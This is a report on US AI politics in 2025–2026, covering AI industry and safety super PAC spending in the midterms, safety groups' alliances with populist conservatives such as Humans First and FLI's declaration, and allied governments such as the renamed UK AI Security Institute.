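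Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. In a press release quoted by Fortune (2025), it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Critics of describing AI development as a race with China had warned that companies would use fear of China to fight domestic regulation.

The Leading the Future network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge sum, punishing candidates who favor regulation and rewarding possible allies in both parties. The money can have an effect even if it is never spent, because candidates may keep quiet to avoid an attack. Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have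 to disclose its donors.

In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings showed that its three super PACs had raised only $75.8 million by July and spent $24.7 million on races, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter tracking technology money in politics. Pledges and money held by the nonprofit may explain the gap. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

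### Public First

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, to counter Leading the Future. The parent organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) and can keep its donors secret. It has three super PACs.

| Super PAC | Candidates it supports | Raised | Spent on races |
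|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Either party | $4.91 million by September 30 | Nothing directly |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson | Democrats | $20.74 million by September 30 | $18.49 million by December 1 |
| Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart | Republicans | $5.1 million by mid-2026 | $7.4 million by mid-2026 |

The first two rows come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and the third from Citation Needed's *Public First*. Adding up the "raised" column would count some money more than once, because these groups pass money to one another. A super PAC can appear to spend more than it has raised, because it must report large campaign purchases within a day or two but reports donations much less often.

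Anthropic is the largest publicly known donor. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Transformer's list of donors, Anthropic employees also gave about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that the Public First super PAC had raised, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei. Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave smaller amounts.

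Anthropic (2026) listed four priorities it shared with Public First Action: transparency from frontier developers, opposition to federal preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, chip export controls, and rules on the "nearest-term high risks" of biological weapons and cyberattacks. ARI had held nearly the same positions since 2025. Like ARI's comment on the AI Action Plan, the list left out loss of control, although Anthropic mentioned that danger earlier in its announcement.

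Two newer groups on the safety side, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly spent money against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Tech workers and teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance, and Democratic strategists run Tomorrow Together. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls both groups "AI populists" because they care more about who controls AI than about the technology's dangers.

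Transformer's tracker of federal filings, cited by Gage, shows that by November 6 the safety side, including the populists, had spent $44.4 million on congressional races and the industry side $27.9 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker, which put the combined total at $79 million across 68 seats. The industry had raised more but left much of it unspent, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

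### Alex Bores in Manhattan

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for the open House seat in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly.

Estimates of the spending for Bores differ because they count different groups. Citation Needed found $13.2 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counted $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs. Jobs and Democracy must have spent most of its $13.2 million in the last two weeks, because a filing in the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put its spending on the race at $3.9 million by June 10.

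In March, each network had a poll that favored its side. Public First's poll showed Bores leading with 20 percent, one point ahead of assemblyman Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's poll showed Bores at 11 percent and Lasher at 6, both well behind Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* concluded that the effect of the advertising was still very unclear.

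Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future, because observers had expected Lasher to win and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had provided $10 million in support of him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them, and he pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

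Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million without getting a representative who agreed with it. Public First lost too. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". He thought both networks were mainly signaling to other politicians either the opposition they would face or the help they could expect if they supported regulation.

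Leading the Future's signal doesn't seem to have frightened many people. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. The threat also prompted donations to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating because he feared a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would keep politicians quiet. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, bringing its total to more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

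### The November results

After New York, Leading the Future avoided most close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

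The two sides also met in several House races.

| District | Industry side | Safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's 25th | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | By mid-2026 Public First had spent $857,400 for Scott Singer, a Republican, and $740,300 against another Republican | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st | Leading the Future spent $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint | Flint lost |
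| North Carolina's 1st | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout, a Republican | Guardrails Alliance opposed Buckhout | Buckhout lost |

The Democrats supported by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and will now serve in Congress. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Party explains most of these results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress, so almost any group that supported Democrats or opposed Republicans would have done well. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost, but Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. Florida fits the party explanation, because the Democrat won there even though the industry had backed the Democrat and the safety side had backed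 the Republican. The best counterexample is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed.

The networks' overall win rates are even less informative, because super PACs can raise them by spending small amounts on candidates who are certain to win. CNBC reported that by the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI money followed a similar pattern. Both networks supported the same Republican Senate candidate in Oklahoma, Kevin Hern, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*.

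### What the votes show about AI

Particle News reported that the networks on both sides mostly ran primary advertisements about immigration, Trump and health care. Voters who saw them often learned nothing about AI, so a vote for a candidate who promised cheaper health care doesn't show support for or opposition to safety testing.

Polls give mixed evidence of how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues.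 AI ranked 29th, although its importance had grown faster than that of any other issue. People may call an issue important when a pollster names it but still care more about others.

The local votes on data centers are better evidence because voters were answering a single question. Opponents won 40 of 41 such measures, in ten states. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. But someone can oppose a data center because of electricity prices or the land it takes up without having an opinion on catastrophic risk. Safety groups can fairly say that the AI industry is unpopular, but not that voters chose their policies.

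### Anthropic's money and nonpartisan standing

Public First's reliance on Anthropic is a weakness. Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company and notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business. ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations to protect its independence, but its president has now built Public First, which accepted $40 million from Anthropic.

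Anthropic may not have provided most of Public First Action's money. The group's own fundraising figures imply that Anthropic's share was less than 40 percent by late July, but outsiders can't check this because most of the other donors are secret.

When Anthropic made its first donation, it replied to the charge of self-interest by arguing that good AI governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also wants transparency rules to apply only to the developers of the most powerful models, which counters the suspicion that it wants to burden smaller rivals. In July it went further and called for governments to be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm, which could cost the company a great deal. But Anthropic also supports chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, and because it already tests its models, a testing law would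 burden it less than companies that don't.

Anthropic adds that Public First Action can't use either donation to influence an election. The donations can still help campaigns indirectly, because they can pay for public education and policy work, which leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action had given Jobs and Democracy PAC about $15.4 million by the end of September.

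Election spending also makes it harder for Carson to present ARI as nonpartisan, since he leads the super PAC that supports Democrats. Public First responds that it has a Republican arm of equal standing. By mid-2026 the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Outside Bores's race in Manhattan, however, it had spent only $2.4 million supporting Democrats, less than it spent supporting Republicans.

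ARI has not visibly lost Republican allies over this. The chip bills it favored were still advancing in December with Republican sponsors. Research groups such as IAPS face a more indirect risk. IAPS is part of a charity and is barred from supporting candidates, but people who distrust the safety movement may not distinguish between a think tank and a super PAC. Curi reported in October that Trump's allies had begun attacking Anthropic together with safety advocates connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement from which many of these groups draw staff and donors. The super PACs gave the administration a new reason to treat safety advocates as political opponents, but they did not create this hostility. The White House had already removed a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI in April, before most of the election money was spent.

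## Alliances with populist conservatives

By 2026, some of President Trump's most loyal supporters were asking for stricter AI rules than most safety advocates had requested, even though Trump's allies spent much of that year attacking those advocates. Two safety organizations helped bring these supporters together. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up a populist group called Humans First, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered unions, churches and Trump supporters behind a declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

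### Why the populist right took up AI

Republican voters were uneasy about AI before anyone organized them. In a 2025 Pew poll cited in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The activists and politicians who spoke for these voters gave several reasons for concern, most of which had little to do with frontier models.

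Republican opponents of the 2025 moratorium cited both child protection and states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, told Woolf that the moratorium would have undone a child protection law her state had just passed, though she still wanted Texas to regulate lightly. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI", according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

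Steve Bannon has warned for more than a year about job losses from AI. His audience also distrusts technology companies for reasons that predate chatbots. Amy Kremer, who now chairs Humans First, blames "Big Tech billionaires" for removing Trump from social media and silencing people who questioned official accounts of COVID. In a newspaper column, Kremer (2026) told AI billionaires that "our values and movement are not for sale".

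The religious objection comes closest to the safety groups' own concern. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. He called this "man's place in the cosmos" and thought it was the central issue for the right. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, considers the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". This objection doesn't depend on any forecast of disaster, so it would remain even if researchers learned to make superintelligence safe, which would remove much of the safety groups' case against building it.

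Allen took this argument to churches. In March 2026 he told several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas, whose pastor is a longtime Trump ally, that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with AI. One self-described Trump supporter there told a reporter that she wanted development to slow down to allow more research (Gold, in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*). But not all religious conservatives want a slowdown. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly" and not slow down.

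The Alliance for Secure AI tries to connect everyday worries about AI with catastrophic ones. Steinhauser, its chief executive, is a former organizer for the conservative Tea Party movement. Peyton Hornberger, who runs the nonprofit's communications, divides public concerns into immediate harms, such as chatbots that exploit children, and long-term or existential threats. Immediate harms usually draw people in first. The Miami Herald described a pastor in Austin, Texas, who hosted a discussion with the leader of the related Alliance for Secure AI Action after hearing about a marriage damaged by an AI companion.

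The Institute for Family Studies, whose poll had found that Trump voters opposed the moratorium, also moved from family policy toward frontier AI. In 2026 it signed FLI's declaration, and Michael Toscano of the institute signed a letter asking Trump to test powerful models. Other conservatives stayed closer to child safety. The Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) introduced the new group with a video of parents of children harmed by chatbots.

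### AI risk at the National Conservatism conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, tried the religious and family arguments at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff. Miller mentioned extinction first but spent most of his talk on education, work, marriage and religion, which he thought superintelligence would ruin even if humanity survived. He had found that many listeners consider extinction too speculative or distant.

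Miller adapted his language more than any group that had written to the White House that spring. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take American jobs without assimilating. Yet his position was close to MIRI's. He asked for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and rejected the idea of a race with China. He said the audience asked good questions and conservative media followed up with interviews.

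That is weak evidence that conservatives accepted his conclusion. Other speakers raised unemployment, censorship and transhumanism (the belief that technology can take people beyond the limits of the human condition). Someone can worry about all of these without fearing extinction. Among safety researchers, the talk drew little interest on one online forum and a fair amount of controversy on another.

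### FLI's meeting in New Orleans

FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that only the US government could have meaningfully controlled AI companies, and that it was now backing them (Nguyen, 2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*). FLI therefore looked for sources of pressure outside Washington.

About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gives the dates as January 26 to 28. FLI co-founder Max Tegmark had tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. Guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, and progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president.

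FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all went on to run competing AI companies, had signed its 2017 principles for AI research. Emilia Javorsky of FLI said that corporate interests tend to dominate any such meeting because of their size and money.

FLI published the result in March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. The ones that matter most for catastrophic risk are:

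- **Superintelligence:** Nobody should develop it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.
- **Control:** Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and developers must not design them to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.
- **Oversight:** Independent bodies must review highly autonomous systems before development and have the authority to prohibit them.
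- **Liability:** Developers should answer for inadequate safety controls, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm should face criminal penalties.

Other principles include protecting children from emotional manipulation, denying AI legal personhood and opposing monopolies. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed, including Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the American Federation of Teachers.

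A year earlier, FLI had presented its off-switch proposal to the White House as protection for the presidency. In the declaration, it did not need that framing and asked for more, including a ban on superintelligence. Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle won approval from 94 percent of the people at the meeting, so the ban had wide support there. But the attendees had accepted FLI's invitation, and later signatories could care about only a few of the 33 principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor body, supported the declaration's "spirit" and attached its own statement on collective bargaining, copyright and workers' rights.

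FLI also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters. In it, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 80 percent preferred keeping humans in charge, "with strong oversight and limits", to fast and lightly regulated AI. The second result is weaker than it looks because the question paired a reassuring-sounding option with a reckless-sounding one and mentioned no drawbacks for either.

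### Humans First, from CAIS project to conservative group

Joe Allen attended the New Orleans meeting while he was helping to start Humans First. By May 2025 he had summed up his views in those two words, and around that time he began thinking about a movement for both Trump supporters and disaffected liberals. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the executive director and managing director of CAIS. Allen told Transformer that they began discussing a new group in the summer. Hendrycks had published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper written for officials, a few months earlier, and the new group would appeal to voters instead.

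In January 2026, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organization in California that would become Humans First. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organizers, said in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money to be repaid from donations.

The founders planned a nonpartisan organization with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing. CAIS members asked Steinhauser and others who could lead the right, and he recommended Kremer. She had organized some of the first Tea Party protests and co-founded Women for Trump. She also denied that Trump had lost the 2020 election and helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol, although she took no part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her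 ability to gather crowds, and her loyalty to Trump was useful to a group trying to influence him.

Humans First held at least nine town halls in March, beginning in Florida, where it backed Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to get a parent's permission to use companion chatbots. In New York, organizers asked the 50 to 75 people gathered in a church hall to support a pledge by politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their major investors.

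During that meeting, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared an essay online that called Humans First a vehicle for left-wing donors. His post drew more than 21 million views. A month later, in April, Humans First announced it was becoming an organization of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair.

Kremer said the original plan "was a great idea, but in reality, it just wasn't going to work", because the left and right use different language and organize differently (Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026)). Transformer concluded that attacks from the right also played a significant role. Both explanations are plausible, since conservative activists would have found it harder to trust Kremer if she shared an organization with Harris supporters, and the attacks came from people with access to the president.

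Two of the group's original leaders left because of the split. Allen left because he wanted to stay outside the parties. McCoy left after helping to set up the left wing as a separate organization, a process that was still under way in August. Humans First hired six advisers and staff, many of whom had worked on Trump's campaigns or in his administration. One, Cathy Latham, had signed an alternate certificate declaring that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

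### The letter of May 18, 2026

The new group Humans First sent Trump a letter in mid-May, and Axios published it on May 18. More than 60 of the president's allies signed it, including Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser and Miller. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Jason Van Beek, who had lobbied the Senate for FLI during the moratorium fight, also signed (The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*).

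The signatories wanted an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. They compared these requirements to the controls on nuclear material and aircraft. They listed bioweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and financial manipulation among the dangers, much as IAPS and ARI had in 2025. They also added a populist complaint about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

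Bannon and the pastors were now asking, in the name of America First, for government approval before release, which had been the central idea of the defunct Center for AI Policy. IAPS and ARI had asked for much less. IAPS wanted voluntary testing, and ARI wanted safeguards at companies that took federal money.

The more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter urging him to vet AI before release did not get mandatory testing. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reported that even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval, and the order Trump signed in June kept testing voluntary. The letter did make it harder to portray mandatory testing as a left-wing demand, which is probably why critics put so much effort into questioning who was behind it.

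### The turn to data centers

In June, Humans First announced a national day of protest against the "unchecked expansion of AI data centers". Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported 13 planned rallies then. The campaign held 142 demonstrations on July 18, according to Weisberger's *The newest bipartisan issue* (2026).

Opposition to data centers gave Humans First far more supporters than model testing was likely to. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 14 percent of respondents said they would support a data center for AI in their own community. But the group's requests had moved a long way from the May letter, and a company could meet all of them and still train a dangerous model. Kremer and other organizers wanted open planning decisions, protection for water and the environment, well-paid union jobs and ways to hold developers to their promises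 (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026, *US data center protests go national as backlash grows*).

Blocking enough data centers would slow AI development, which many safety advocates would welcome. However, Kremer said she did not support moratoriums on approving data centers, though some people who joined her protests did. Hernando County, Florida, already had a one-year moratorium, and a local group there wanted a permanent ban.

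A protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, showed how loosely the national group and the local ones were connected. More than 30 people marched, and those Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the march, learned that day about Kremer's part in January 6 and said her focus was "on opposing the data center."

The protests also put Kremer at odds with the president she hoped to persuade. On August 31 Trump wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor" (Axios, *Let data reign*, 2026). Ten days later, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) described Kremer's plan for a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour through key midterm states. Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee, and the tour was likely to cause trouble for her own party's candidates in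 close races. By late September it had stopped in Lincoln, Illinois (Raju, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*, 2026), and it later went to Brigham City, Utah (KSL, *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*).

Humans First entered the midterms as a conservative protest group, led by a Trump loyalist and known mainly for opposing data centers. But Kremer was still making the case for AI safety to lawmakers in late July. As of August, the group had not repaid CAIS.

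### The charge of manufactured grassroots support

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, wrote the essay that Sacks shared. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* argues that Humans First is "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. According to Schachtel, effective altruists could not persuade conservatives to support AI regulation under their own name, so they built an organization that appeared unconnected to them. The evidence is much stronger for some of his claims than for others.

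| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| CAIS staff created Humans First | True. Two of them incorporated it, and CAIS lent it money. |
| Dustin Moskovitz's money paid for it | Possible, but only indirectly. His philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. No direct gift to Humans First is known. |
| CAIS recruited conservatives to lead it | True of Kremer. Allen was already campaigning against AI when he met CAIS. |
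| Its public support is fake | Contradicted by the protests. A Republican consultant's claim that photos of them were AI-generated appears to be wrong. |
| Its real purpose is censorship | Weak. The May letter concerns weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, although it also mentions disinformation. |

Schachtel conceded that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI might be genuine. He wrote that the coalition's founders had not built these views but "harvested them". That fairly describes what CAIS did, but it undermines the word "astroturf", because most political organizing is finding people who already agree and giving them something to join.

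Humans First and CAIS responded differently. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." CAIS wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", although it had taken millions from the movement's largest donor. Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years, that she did not know who he was, and that Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined. Her last claim is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's account that CAIS members were looking for someone to fill her job.

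Humans First could settle much of the argument by publishing its finances. Kremer would not tell Transformer the size of the loan, and the group did not answer a question about other funders. Until it discloses this information, conservatives have a legitimate reason to ask who funds it.

The critics have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against right-wing supporters of AI regulation. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, put effective altruist spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes general grantmaking and left-of-center political causes as well as AI policy. Humans First announced in April that it was separating from its left wing, partly to answer its critics, but in June The Daily Wire still cited NBC's March reporting on the group's progressive organizers as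 evidence against its conservative credentials.

### Where the allies disagree

Many of the new allies do not believe in the existential risk that led the safety groups to seek them out. Allen was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, though he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. The public seems to share his priorities. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*). A politician could satisfy most populist voters with laws on chatbots and electricity prices, without regulating frontier models.

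Republican voters may also object to the May letter's proposal, which would give the government the power to approve or block every dangerous new model. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 61 percent of these voters were not confident that the government could regulate AI effectively.

Money from Anthropic divides the AI safety movement. Spitfire News reported that Humans First promoted a pledge in New York asking politicians to refuse support from 11 companies, including Anthropic. A month earlier, Anthropic had made its first gift to Public First Action, another group in the movement.

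Progressives who joined these alliances risked supporting policies they opposed. Spitfire News noted that nearly everyone at the New York meeting raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance, yet the group supported a Florida bill that would probably require people to prove their age with identity documents. Republican officials would also enforce many of the laws such a coalition might pass. In New Jersey, some prospective protesters worried that marching with Humans First would mean supporting immigration raids and attacks on women's rights.

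Some safety advocates think such alliances are worth the drawbacks. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that "ideological discomfort is essential" to a broad movement. For CAIS, that discomfort includes having launched a group whose chair, Kremer, spread false claims about the 2020 election. CAIS launched the group when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Kremer's record was an advantage with Trump but is likely to be a handicap with Democrats.

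## Work with allied governments

Safety organizations that had lost influence over the White House could also turn to other governments. Before the Paris summit, Chatham House had urged Britain and the European Union to fill the gap Washington was leaving. But few American groups seem to have moved much of their work abroad, and in 2025 the allies were retreating from AI safety too. Britain later changed course, mainly on the advice of its own AI Security Institute.

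### How much effort went abroad

The American groups put most of their effort into Washington, state capitals and the midterms. There is little sign among them of the new offices, foreign staff or grants for policy work in London or Brussels that a large move abroad would have produced.

ControlAI is the best example of a safety organization that lobbies several governments. It has been briefing British lawmakers about extinction risk since November 2024, and says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. Trump won the election that same month, so the AI policies he adopted in 2025 can't have prompted the briefings.

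ControlAI's expansion beyond Britain looks hasty in places. Its *Campaign Statement* for Germany includes a sentence about what Canada should negotiate and invites members of the House of Lords to sign. The group seems to have copied a campaign that worked in Britain to other countries, including the United States. This is nearly the opposite of American groups moving abroad.

MIRI wrote for an international audience. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its treaty proposal, argues that governments would need a response even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10 percent. But the proposal developed an existing goal, since MIRI had wanted a worldwide halt since at least 2024.

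Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) kept its focus on the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which affected every American ally. According to ARI, Brad Carson objected that the decision "risks America's edge in AI innovation". He also wanted clear rules that applied equally to all companies.

### The allies' retreat in 2025

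Groups that looked abroad in 2025 would have found many governments moving in the same direction as Washington. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that June without using the word "safety". In a voluntary code published two years earlier, the G7 had asked developers to test their models for biological threats and self-replication.

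Counting uses of the word "safety" is a crude test, since several American groups dropped the word but kept most of their requests. The G7 dropped the substance as well. It raised concerns about strain on power grids and people missing out on the technology, but did not mention AI-assisted biological threats or deepfake fraud.

Kraus found the same trend elsewhere. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act, and Britain kept delaying its AI bill. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had been very different. RUSI, a British defense think tank, described it as unique in taking seriously the possibility that companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence.

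Allied governments opposed AI rules partly because of Trump's influence and partly to protect their own industries. France had proposed rules for general-purpose models, but 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing them. This was a year before Trump won the 2024 election. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and a French startup, Mistral, began raising large sums. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the AI Act could kill the company. Safety groups therefore could not assume that allied governments would resist Washington on their behalf.

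Some cooperation on risk continued. Kraus's examples include an agreement between the Canadian and British AI institutes, the first AI dialogue between Britain and China, and the International AI Safety Report, which Britain supports.

### The renaming of the UK institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

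That was mostly true of its work on catastrophic risk. The UK AISI would still study weapons and cyberattacks, and it gained a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. But it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although Britain had pledged in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department covered bias.

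AI Now, an American institute that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the UK AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. It saw the government turning toward using frontier AI in defense and warned that these systems have their own security flaws.

Kyle's letter to the committee also addressed loss of control. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. Four months later, Lutnick's mandate for CAISI left out loss of control. The two governments had adopted similar language, but Britain kept loss of control within its institute's remit. When Britain renamed the institute, it restated the existing focus on catastrophic risks and cut the work on bias.

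The UK AISI's budget also held up fairly well. DSIT, the department that runs it, planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds research, and reports more than £15 million in grants for work on solutions to AI risks. Some researchers who might once have sought public money from the US government could seek it from the UK instead.

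The British and American institutes kept working together after both changed their names. In September 2025, NIST said that besides their joint tests that year, the institutes were developing standards and better ways to measure what models can do. Their public announcements since then have focused more on these methods than on joint tests of particular models.

### The network of institutes

The two institutes also belong to an international network that the Biden administration launched in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Two weeks after Trump's election, just before the network's first meeting, it was already uncertain whether the United States would stay.

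In *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, Haven (2024), a technology policy fellow at Berkeley, advised the network to try to keep its American member by concentrating on existential risks and weapons, giving less attention to bias, and presenting itself as a place to share testing methods rather than a source of regulation. She also suggested tiers of membership, so that members could talk to China without admitting it fully. She based much of this advice on the expectation that Elon Musk would shape Trump's AI policy.

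The network survived, though with less emphasis on existential risk than Haven had suggested. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

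Members confirmed the change at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego. In February 2026, NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, including those at that month's AI summit in India.

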